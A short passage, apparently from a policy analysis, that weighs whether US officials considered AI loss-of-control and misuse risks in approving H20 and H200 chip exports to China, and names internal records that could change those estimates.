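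One can be fairly confident about loss of control, perhaps 90 percent, because the rules, officials' unscripted remarks, the timing and the opponents' arguments all support the same conclusion. Misuse is much harder to judge. When officials approved the H20 and H200, they may have weighed misuse and decided that trade mattered more, or they may not have thought about it, and the public record would be the same either way. The licences for Anthropic's models make the first explanation somewhat more likely, perhaps 60 percent, at least for the decisions in 2026.

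Internal documents could change these estimates. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who is also national security adviser, oversaw a memo on Megaspeed that Lutnick received in May 2026. Senators wanted Lutnick to testify in December. The most useful record would be one of officials discussing what Chinese developers might do with the chips apart from military uses.
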